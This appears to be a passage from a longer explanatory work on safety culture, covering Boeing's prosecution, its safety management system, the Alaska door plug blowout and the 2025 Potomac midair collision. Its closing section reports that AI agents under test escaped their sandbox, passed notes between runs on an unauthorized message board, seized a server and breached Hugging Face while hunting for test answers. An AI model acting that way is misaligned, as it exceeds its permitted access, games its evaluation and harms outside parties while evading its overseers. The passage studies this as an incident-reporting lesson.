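Boeing and the Department of Justice signed a non-prosecution agreement on May 29, 2025, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures. The agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, although the department could have insisted on an independent monitor. The consultant could face some of the same divided loyalties as a unit member. Prosecutors defended the settlement by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing,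 which would then face no further punishment.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he found the objections of the victims' families compelling but concluded that case law did not let him refuse to dismiss it simply because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

The families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department had not violated their rights in negotiating the 2025 agreement and that the court lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It also held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from that agreement. The families' lawyer objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called this challenge premature in 2023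 and now called it too late.

The Fifth Circuit then declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). As of December 2026, the charge remains dismissed, though the Justice Department can bring it again if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

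## Boeing's safety management system after the crashes

In the three years after the second MAX crash, Boeing adopted most of the practices recommended in aviation for building a safety culture. It opened a confidential reporting portal, appointed a chief safety officer, separated the management of its unit members from the design teams, and wrote a safety management system (SMS) that the FAA accepted. But in January 2024, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX that Boeing had delivered three months earlier without four essential bolts. The following month, an expert panel finished a year-long review of the company and found that employees distrusted the portal and that many did not understand the SMS.

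Boeing's written procedures matched international standards. Its failures came mainly from how people at the company used those procedures and how little anyone checked whether they worked.

### The reforms of 2019 to 2022

When the FAA asked in 2009 whether it should require manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS), Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It preferred voluntary adoption and worried mainly that new rules might disrupt its existing safety systems. In its 2015 settlement, Boeing promised to adopt an SMS, but it was still developing one when the MAX crashed.

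The report that the FAA published for the expert panel lists the changes Boeing made after the crashes.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The board of directors creates a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and starts to consider safety experience when choosing directors |
| 2019 | Boeing opens Speak Up, an internal website for reporting concerns confidentially |
| 2019 | Boeing announces that all its engineers will report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive |
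| 2020 | The board gives itself the power to reclaim bonuses from executives whose violations or negligent supervision compromise safety |
| 2020 | The FAA accepts the SMS of Boeing's commercial airplane division |
| 2021 | Boeing appoints a chief aerospace safety officer |
| 2021 | Boeing separates the administration of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from its design engineers and business units |
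| 2022 | Boeing gives unit members an ombudsperson, a neutral person to advise them on concerns at work |

Some of these changes addressed weaknesses that the MAX programme had exposed. The chief project engineer who approved the more powerful MCAS had relied on engineers who did not formally report to him. Under the new structure, engineers could raise concerns to the top of the company without going through the managers responsible for the delivery schedule.

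The SMS was voluntary because Part 5 of the federal regulations did not yet apply to manufacturers. The FAA's acceptance meant the system met the intent of Part 5 and of ICAO's standards.

### What the expert panel did

Congress ordered the review in the certification law it passed after the crashes. The FAA chose the members, who included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing and two NASA specialists in safety culture and human factors. They first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024.

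The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had carried out. It also held over 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with people from Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites or spoke by video, and ranged from production-line workers to a member of the board. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

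The reviewers repeatedly asked Boeing for evidence that it put safety above all other priorities. The documents, surveys and interviews did not show the commitment Boeing described. In August 2023, during the review, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The new wording is closer to Paul O'Neill's idea of safety as a prerequisite, but employees would notice the difference only if it changed what their managers did.

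### Why employees bypassed Speak Up

Boeing's SMS manual named Speak Up as a preferred way to report concerns. Employees told the panel they would rather talk to their manager than use any formal system. They did not understand which system to use for which problem, and they doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. The panel recommended that Boeing both strengthen the portal's anonymity and explain it better, so it is unclear how much of the weakness was real and how much was only feared, though either would discourage reports. Boeing ran Speak Up itself, so the portal lacked the independence of a system run by NASA.

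Boeing had also given employees good reason to worry, because a manager who decided pay, promotions and discipline might have to investigate safety reports, including reports about people in the manager's own chain of command.

According to the panel, some Boeing employees hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation, because the managers who might investigate their reports could also influence their pay. Suppose an inspector reports that a supervisor tells staff to skip a check whenever a delivery is due. The manager who investigates might also set that supervisor's production targets and later help decide the inspector's raise. The manager may be fair, but the inspector has to decide whether to report before finding out. The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust.

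People who did file reports didn't always learn the outcome. The panel asked Boeing to tell them how the investigation was progressing and how it ended, and to inform the whole company of any resulting changes.

The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved the concerns employees raised with their managers, and managers did not consistently enter them in the SMS. Telling a manager about a problem can still be a healthy sign, because a mechanic who does so presumably trusts the manager to some extent, and the manager may be able to fix the problem that day.

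A company can lose important information this way. Suppose mechanics on three shifts each tell their manager that the instructions for fitting a part are confusing. Each manager explains the instructions and considers the matter closed. Nobody learns that three people had the same difficulty, so nobody rewrites the instructions, and a fourth mechanic fits the part incorrectly. The panel recommended that Boeing also document and track informal reports, and assess their risk within the SMS.

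Boeing had an Aviation Safety Action Program in Washington state with the machinists' union and the FAA. Not every Boeing site had one, and the panel wanted the company to establish them everywhere.

Boeing also ran a "Seek, Speak & Listen" campaign, which encouraged employees to look for other views, raise concerns and learn from one another. The panel saw attention to speaking, but little or none to seeking or listening. Most evaluations of CRM also focus more on speaking than on seeking or listening.

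### Pay and furloughs as means of retaliation

The panel concluded that the ODA reorganization had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, and that Boeing communicated the members' independence effectively. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which helps determine who loses work first when the company cuts back.

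Both forms of retaliation are hard to prove. A manager who gives a unit member a smaller raise can cite many other reasons, and the effect of a low furlough ranking may not appear for years. Some unit members told the panel that their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received assignments they had not requested.

Boeing had also only partly put the new structure into practice. Some engineers in the ODA unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Company supervisors, who had authority over unit members' pay and careers, also took part in the annual audits of the work those members did for the FAA.

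The rules against interference also made some engineers and unit members reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated discussion could look like improper pressure. Boeing had reason to encourage these discussions, since a unit member who explains a requirement early in a design can prevent problems later. The panel recommended making it clear that unit members can mentor their colleagues without compromising their independence.

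The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its ODA reforms had worked. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms. Boeing could have checked whether the reorganization had made unit members feel safer by repeating the questions from its 2016 survey on undue pressure.

According to FAA staff, the agency's managers also sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team overseeing the ODA, without consulting either. The House committee had reported similar cases.

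### An SMS beside the real work

The panel thought Boeing had written its SMS documents mainly to comply with ICAO and FAA requirements. The documents described the duties of people with SMS jobs in detail, but mostly implied what everyone else should do. Boeing also kept changing them. When it revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, the only explanation it gave was "Major Rewrite".

Boeing used James Reason's five components of a safety culture, but described an informed culture mainly as employees completing their training and managers making sure they could get it. By that description, Boeing could have an informed culture even if its executives lacked the knowledge of current conditions that Reason had in mind.

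Boeing similarly measured its SMS training by how many employees finished it, and did not test what they could do afterwards. Every employee had to take a course each year from 2021 to 2023. The courses improved, from an academic introduction in the first year to realistic scenarios in the third.

The SMS also had an unclear relationship with Boeing's existing safety processes. Employees told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt those processes and should operate in parallel. Boeing had asked the FAA for nearly the same arrangement in 2009. Keeping a proven process is sensible, but panel members could not tell which measurements came from the old systems and which from the SMS. Employees across all disciplines doubted that the SMS would last, so they had little reason to change their habits for it.

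The gap most relevant to the MAX was that Boeing had no detailed procedure for identifying which business decisions affect safety. It had detailed procedures for evaluating product decisions under its SMS, and used the system for some business decisions too. But an SMS triggered only by design changes could have missed the simulator-training discount in the Southwest contract.

The panel was more positive about Boeing's SMS Champions Program, which trained selected employees to explain the system to their colleagues in terms of their own work. It also welcomed Boeing's plans to rebuild its expertise in human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. Boeing's human factors specialists had once set the standard for cockpit design, but reorganizations, staff cuts and the relocation of the headquarters had weakened their influence.

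### How much of a bonus depended on safety

Boeing's board told shareholders that it used product safety in setting executives' pay. The panel used the board's published figures to calculate how much product safety affected the 2022 annual bonus.

Boeing scored the company's overall performance for 2022 at 116%, against a target of 100%. Operational performance contributed 15 of the 116 percentage points. Product safety, one of its five parts, contributed 5 of those 15 points, or about 4% of the total award.

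A hypothetical executive with a target bonus of $1 million, whose payment depended only on the company's score, would have received $1.16 million, including $50,000 for product safety. If product safety had scored zero, the bonus would still have been above target, at $1.11 million.

Safety also affected pay outside the annual formula. The board consulted its safety committee when it judged individual executives, and could reclaim bonuses in serious cases. Executives also had to complete SMS training to meet a condition of their long-term awards, although this again measured attendance. A larger safety bonus might not help if it depended on having few reported problems, because executives would then profit when employees kept quiet. Still, an executive choosing between a delivery target and a safety concern in 2022 had little direct financial reason to choose safety.

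### How far to trust the panel

Boeing had considerable influence over what the panel saw. All requests went through two company contacts, and members signed non-disclosure agreements with both Boeing and the FAA. The agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report and prevented members from using assistants to search for evidence. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees treated the interviews as an audit. These conditions would tend to make people more guarded, so the panel may have heard less criticism than employees had.

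Other weaknesses could bias the findings in either direction. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and rarely gave numbers. It reported that "many" employees could not explain the SMS, for example, which could mean 30% or 80% of them. It did not explain how it selected interviewees. Two of the sources were union surveys, and unions sometimes have disputes with management. The panel also had no comparable manufacturer to measure Boeing against, and employees at other large companies might be equally vague about their safety programmes.

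The panel's most useful findings are about structure and do not depend on how many people complained. It found that Boeing's rules let managers investigate reports from their own chain of command, and that Boeing did not measure competence after training. The evidence that these faults made aircraft less safe is weaker, because Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents and the panel did not try to connect its findings to any defect. The investigation of the door plug provides some of that connection.

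### The door plug and its missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was climbing through 14,830 feet, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off its fuselage. The plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filled an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Air rushed out of the cabin, taking passengers' belongings with it. The cockpit door swung open and injured a flight attendant, and seven passengers also had minor injuries. All 177 people aboard survived.

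The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, where Ed Pierson had warned about rushed work in 2018:

1. On September 18, 2023, workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets nearby. Nobody created the record that Boeing required when workers removed a part.
2. The next day workers closed the plug without the four bolts that stop it from sliding upward. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for particular technicians, but none of them were working at the time.
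3. Because there was no record of the removal, no quality inspector checked the plug.
4. The plug crept upward over the following flights until it came free.

Inspectors relied on the removal record to know that there was something to check, so a single omission disabled both safeguards. A company cannot find missing records by reading the ones it has. It has to compare its records with the aircraft, or ask mechanics how often they open something without writing it down.

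According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight needed to follow the removal process consistently and correctly. The agency asked Boeing to write clearer instructions on when workers need to create a removal record, and to train them regularly in how to decide. These recommendations suggest that other workers with the same training could easily have made the same mistake. By Reason's substitution test, punishing whoever left out the record would have done Boeing little good compared with hearing how confusing the procedure was.

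The NTSB also concluded that in the two years before the accident, Boeing's SMS was inadequate, did not proactively identify and reduce risks, and lacked formal FAA oversight. The FAA had accepted the SMS before this period. Acceptance showed that the system had the right parts, but the FAA had no formal process for checking whether a voluntary system found hazards.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* describes "repetitive and systemic" failures to follow the removal process, which should have given Boeing plenty of warning. The NTSB recommended that Boeing revise its risk management to find the root causes of such failures and evaluate whether its corrections worked. An SMS is supposed to do both from the start. Boeing apparently kept correcting the removal process without establishing that the corrections had any effect.

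The FAA also missed the pattern, and the NTSB cited the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. The NTSB recommended that the FAA keep inspection records for more than five years and give inspectors access to them so they could recognize recurring problems.

In June 2022, the Department of Transportation's inspector general announced an audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 production, after Congress, the FAA and the inspector general's office had received complaints about defects and undue pressure on staff, as AIN (2022) reported. The door plug blew out while the audit was still under way. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published that October, found those processes ineffective. It made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

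In some fabrication and sub-assembly work in the Puget Sound area and Salt Lake City, Boeing let workers inspect their own work, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The FAA acknowledged to the subcommittee that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

The door plug accident supports the expert panel's view that Boeing's SMS was not working as designed, but gives less support to its concern about fear of retaliation. The NTSB attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers can report a confusing procedure only if they notice the confusion and think it worth mentioning, and a mechanic who doesn't realize that a record is required won't know there is a problem to report. The faulty work was also done in Washington, where Boeing's machinists had the strongest reporting programme.

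### Evidence of improvement by 2026

The best evidence in Boeing's favour is that the FAA has restored some of the authority it took away. After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. These certificates, the last step in production, confirm that an aircraft is safe to operate. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks.

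The FAA (2026) announced in July that its production quality findings had been similar in the two sets of weeks over the previous eight months. It therefore returned full authority over these certificates to Boeing from July 20, 2026, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks made for a fairly good comparison because the same factories built both groups of aircraft over the same period, so a difference in the findings would probably have reflected who did the certifying. The result is good evidence that Boeing's unit members were no more lenient than government inspectors at this last step. However, the FAA did not publish the figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the company's authority depended on the outcome.

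The comparison also does not show whether Boeing builds better aircraft than it did in 2023, because a factory could produce the same number of defects in both sets of weeks. The FAA said separately that the data showed consistent production quality. The agency did not claim that the comparison measured culture, and said it would continue to assess Boeing's culture and SMS.

Boeing says it has taken steps to improve its safety culture. According to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026), Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in November that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports risk losing touch, because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. He said employees will keep coming forward if they feel heard, respected "and also protected, and I emphasize protected". The expert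 panel made the same points about reporting. The speech suggests that Ruhmann understands the problem, but it can't show that employees now feel protected.

Boeing has also been more patient about production. It wanted to increase MAX output from 42 aircraft a month to 47, but was held back by delays in the Renton wing shop and said it would not rush, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). In 2018 it had kept increasing production after Pierson's warning. The comparison is encouraging, although the wing delays would have limited production anyway.

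### Penalties, missing records and another audit

In September 2026 the FAA disclosed that Boeing had paid a $3.1 million fine in January, the full amount the agency had sought. Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that the FAA had found hundreds of quality violations at the Renton factory and a supplier's fuselage plant in Wichita, Kansas, between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing had also presented two aircraft for approval that were not airworthy.

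One violation closely matched the expert panel's concerns. A Boeing employee pressured a colleague, who was working on the FAA's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with regulations. The case shows that people doing delegated work still faced pressure after Boeing reorganized its ODA, and that the FAA could detect at least some of it.

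Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, called the fine inadequate and easy for the company to absorb. The $3.1 million fine is roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft if the MAX had required simulator training. The loss of certification authority, which put FAA staff in charge of the last step before delivery, was probably a stronger incentive to improve.

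Missing records also remain a problem. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, reported that the FAA ordered inspections of 787s in November 2026 because Boeing lacked records of certain production checks. The concern is that lightning could ignite a fuel tank. Boeing may have built the affected aircraft years ago, and without the records an airline can't tell whether anyone did the checks, so someone has to inspect the aircraft.

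The Department of Transportation's inspector general announced a new audit on November 20 of how well the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The inspector general cited the door plug accident and an earlier finding that FAA inspectors had not ensured that suppliers did a basic check of whether they could make parts to the approved design. The German trade site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026) that the audit will also cover the FAA's recently revised method for deciding which manufacturers pose the most risk. The FAA said it would cooperate fully.

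An audit of the FAA cannot replace a review of Boeing's culture. In 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to conduct such a review, and use the findings to improve Boeing's SMS and integrate it with the company's quality system. It is unclear whether the FAA has done so, because its July 2026 announcement mentioned only the agency's own assessment of Boeing's SMS and culture. An independent panel could repeat the questions asked in 2023 and compare the answers. Ideally, it would publish the numbers, and company lawyers would not brief the interviewees. The panel could also judge the FAA's part in Boeing's problems more freely than the FAA can.

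On November 9, Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's commercial division, told employees that the division would cut about 5% of its workforce because production was growing more slowly than planned, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing to cut 5% of commercial airplane workforce as production ramp slows* (2026). Boeing will cut the roughly 2,500 jobs through attrition and layoffs, and plans to send layoff notices in December.

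The cuts could worsen two of the problems the expert panel identified. The panel warned that experienced unit members were leaving faster than Boeing replaced them, and that managers could use furlough rankings to punish people who raised concerns. Nobody has shown that managers are doing this in the current layoffs, but employees who have filed a Speak Up report or refused to approve an aircraft will be watching who loses their job. Boeing could partly reassure them by having someone outside the production managers' chain of command check whether people who raised concerns were more likely to be laid off than their colleagues.

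## The 2025 Washington collision and warnings that went unused

The FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system (SMS) without checking whether it found hazards. The agency's own Air Traffic Organization, which runs US air traffic control, also had an SMS. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Eagle jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Controllers at the airport had proposed changes at the collision site, first in 2013 and again in 2022.

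### A helicopter route beneath a runway approach

National Airport lies on the west bank of the Potomac River. Most airplanes arriving from the south land on runway 1, the longest. About 7% turn across the river to runway 33 instead, often because controllers want more space between arrivals on runway 1. Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank beneath the approach to runway 33, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

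According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Most of the Army pilots interviewed after the accident assumed that staying below the maximum altitude would keep them clear of landing airplanes. Two of the four pilots interviewed from PSA, the airline that operated the jet, didn't know the helicopter routes existed.

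On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. At 8:43 p.m. he asked the crew of flight 5342 to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, and they agreed. At 8:46 he told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. Because of poor radio reception, the helicopter crew did not hear the word "circling", a clue that the jet would turn away from the others. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, but he was probably looking at a different airplane.

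Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds during the instruction and blocked the key words. The jet's collision-warning system had just announced "Traffic, traffic", but below 900 feet it does not give a descending crew escape instructions. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have believed they were under their altitude limit.

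### What the data and the reports contained

After the collision, the FAA's pooled data programme, ASIAS, counted how often airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024 they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. That definition is very broad, and in many of these cases the helicopter pilot may have been watching the airplane and passing it legally. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about one for every 11,000 commercial flights into or out of the airport.

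A separate analysis of radar data from 2018 to early 2025 found that helicopters on Route 4 and the adjoining Route 1 had 348 encounters within 500 feet, roughly the distance at which the FAA considers an encounter a near midair collision. In the 13 months before the accident, helicopters exceeded the altitude limit at least once on 260 of the 523 flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft collided.

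Pilots and controllers had reported some of the close calls themselves.

| Type of report | Period | All reports about the airport | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 | 1 in 190 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 520 | 26 | 1 in 20 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 | 1 in 1,900 |

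The rows can't be added together, because a pilot and a controller may have reported the same event. NASA's confidential system held 33 such reports dating back to 1988. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and suggested better separation. Other reports described three problems that were also present on the night of the collision: conflicts on the approach to runway 33, helicopters above their altitude limit, and the difficulty of one controller working both positions.

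### The proposals to move or mark Route 4

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Tower controllers formed a helicopter working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295. One member told the NTSB that the proposal went to the tower's manager, but knew of no action or formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route could not be removed "due to continuity of government operations or security". Investigators found no documents recording the requests or the answers, so the account of them relies on participants' memories.

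The group's later proposal is better documented. In 2022 it suggested marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, where encounters flagged by the FAA's software suggested a higher risk of collision. One was where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA office that publishes the charts received the request in 2023. It adopted the group's changes to the boundaries of nearby helicopter zones, which were meant to reduce noise, but declined to mark the hotspots. Its manager testified that "hotspot" applied to movement on the ground and was not in the chart specification.

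A label on a chart might not have prevented the collision, since the helicopter crew believed they could see the jet. But the office had refused to add the hotspots to the chart because they did not fit its format, and nobody seems to have asked afterward what else could reduce the risk.

### Why the FAA's safety programmes missed the pattern

The FAA's national monitoring did not separate helicopters from an airport's other traffic, so Washington did not stand out. One common measure of risk is how often a collision-warning system orders a crew to climb or descend. Near Washington this happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems do not give those orders below 900 feet, so the measure could not detect a conflict between a helicopter on Route 4 and a jet about to land. The systems issue milder alerts at lower altitudes,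 but about half of the airliners using the airport did not save them for later analysis.

Another FAA program automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mostly for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near midair collision. A helicopter pilot who had accepted visual separation could pass very close to an airplane without anyone breaking a rule, so reviewers who judged each case separately could find nothing wrong each time.

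Organizations outside the FAA knew even less. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Its brigade in Washington had received no hazard reports from pilots in the year before the accident. PSA read its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's data on close encounters. Helicopter operators usually did not learn that they had set off an airliner's warning system, but one operator that found out changed its procedures.

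The FAA's risk assessments begin when someone proposes a change or identifies an existing problem. The layout of the helicopter routes had hardly changed since 1986, so an assessment of Route 4 depended on someone identifying it as a problem. FAA rules required a review of each helicopter chart every year, which should have provided the opportunity, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart.

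### Fear of retaliation and the limits of candour

The NTSB concluded that managers in the Air Traffic Organization had not encouraged open communication or fostered a just culture. The most serious evidence came from a former quality control specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to early 2022. She said managers often discouraged staff from reporting when aircraft came too close together, because the reports made the facility "look bad". She also said she suffered retaliation after repeatedly raising concerns, and eventually took another job in the FAA. The investigators made no formal finding on whether the retaliation happened. Some other employees would talk only because they had retired or soon would.

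Other evidence was more favourable. The tower's controllers said they felt comfortable reporting problems, and they filed about 40 voluntary reports a year. Its operations manager described the safety culture as "robust". Both accounts could be accurate. A confidential report of one mistake poses little threat to a manager, but a specialist whose job is to find patterns of mistakes may embarrass the whole facility.

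Army personnel said they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear does not explain why the pilots hardly used the formal reporting systems. The NTSB could not establish the reason and recommended that the Army survey the pilots. Research on other pilots suggests that some don't report because it takes effort or because they doubt anything will change.

In 2018 the FAA said that all its controllers had completed training in threat and error management, which had grown out of crew resource management. But none of the Washington tower controllers interviewed after the accident knew the term "threat and error management".

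### How clear the warnings were beforehand

Gizmodo quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying that the accident was "100% preventable" and that the data was in the FAA's own systems. Closing Route 4 while runway 33 was in use would almost certainly have prevented this collision. It is less certain that an analyst should have picked out the danger from the national data. After the accident, investigators knew to count encounters between airplanes and helicopters. Before it, those encounters made up about half of one percent of pilots' reports about the airport, and the airport's rate of collision warnings was below average. The counts of close encounters cover only this airport, so they don't show whether it was unusual. An analyst with only these figures might reasonably have investigated somewhere else first.

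The local evidence was much stronger. Before the accident, the controllers had put the collision site on a list of just three hotspots. A reviewer could also have worked out from the charts and the angle of the approach, without accident statistics, that a gap of 75 feet was too small.

Better analysis would have given the controllers a stronger case. Managers would have found it harder to defend the route's altitude limit, for example, if they had known that half of the flights exceeded it. But the working group had no power to change the route. The tower's manager could propose a change, but only a more senior FAA director could approve it. Unlike an ASAP committee, the group was informal, and nobody had to give a reason for rejecting its proposals.

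The FAA had the power to act. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts within seven weeks. A disaster makes such decisions easier, and the FAA still had to find another way for police and medical helicopters to pass. But security concerns had evidently not made the change impossible.

Army pilots said that controllers usually told helicopters to wait north or south of the airport while an airplane landed on runway 33, but each controller decided whether to do so. The tower already had a written agreement with the Army battalion about how its crews would fly the routes. It could probably have made waiting compulsory without redrawing the chart, though this would have caused helicopters some delay.

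### Recommendations and the replies of 2026

The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. Several would make close encounters easier to identify by having the FAA define them objectively, publish a database of where they happen, and promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision. The board also asked the FAA to ensure that the annual chart reviews take place and to require vertical separation between helicopter routes and the paths of landing and departing airplanes. The separation requirement might have ruled out Route 4 whatever the data on encounters showed.

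The NTSB also recommended that the Department of Transportation convene an independent panel on the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture, and that the department's inspector general audit the organization's SMS and data sharing. The FAA would then use the audit to bring airlines, the Army and other outside groups into its safety work at every control facility.

The FAA's official replies appeared in May 2026. The Air Current reported that the agency considered seven recommendations fully addressed and planned to complete more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA said it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions. It had already suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace. That suspension matters more for safety than a new database because it removes the practice that failed over the Potomac. On many other points, the FAA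 said only that it was reviewing or evaluating the recommendation.

The FAA was also vague about cockpit displays that show pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had pressed for these since 2008, and the FAA had refused to require them as recently as November 2024. The FAA now says it will start writing a rule, but that Congress may determine the timing. The Army agreed, at least in principle, with all of the eight recommendations it received except one about how it organizes its safety staff.

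According to The Air Current, the department agreed to audit the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture, but this audit may be less independent than the panel the board had requested. The inspector general planned to begin the audit of the SMS and data sharing by September 2026, separately from the new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers.

None of the recommendations would require a manager to respond in writing to a proposal like the working group's. The FAA could add that requirement itself, because it is rewriting its order on how staff develop and change helicopter routes. It expected to publish the new version in December 2026.

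## Incident reporting by AI developers in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. As at the Washington tower, some employees had noticed part of the problem well before the damage, but the people in charge had not understood it. OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to search its own records and find similar incidents. Two weeks after the disclosure, a group of technology companies proposed a reporting system modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

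### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, both companies test how well it can attack computer systems. They switch off some safeguards so that the results reflect what the model can do, and they normally try to keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. The models work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

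Between July 11 and 13, agents from OpenAI's tests compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own, and announced the breach on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

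On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, its investigators linked that activity to the breach and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) published a first account. OpenAI responded quickly to the alert, but its staff had seen three earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, where agents in separate runs left each other notes, and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the message board |
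| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, tightened access and told the software's maker about the flaw, then resumed testing on July 7 |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. The company is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

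Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that employees were afraid to speak. The responders seem to have treated each event as a separate fault, much as FAA staff reviewed each close encounter near Washington separately. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

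### One disclosure leads to another

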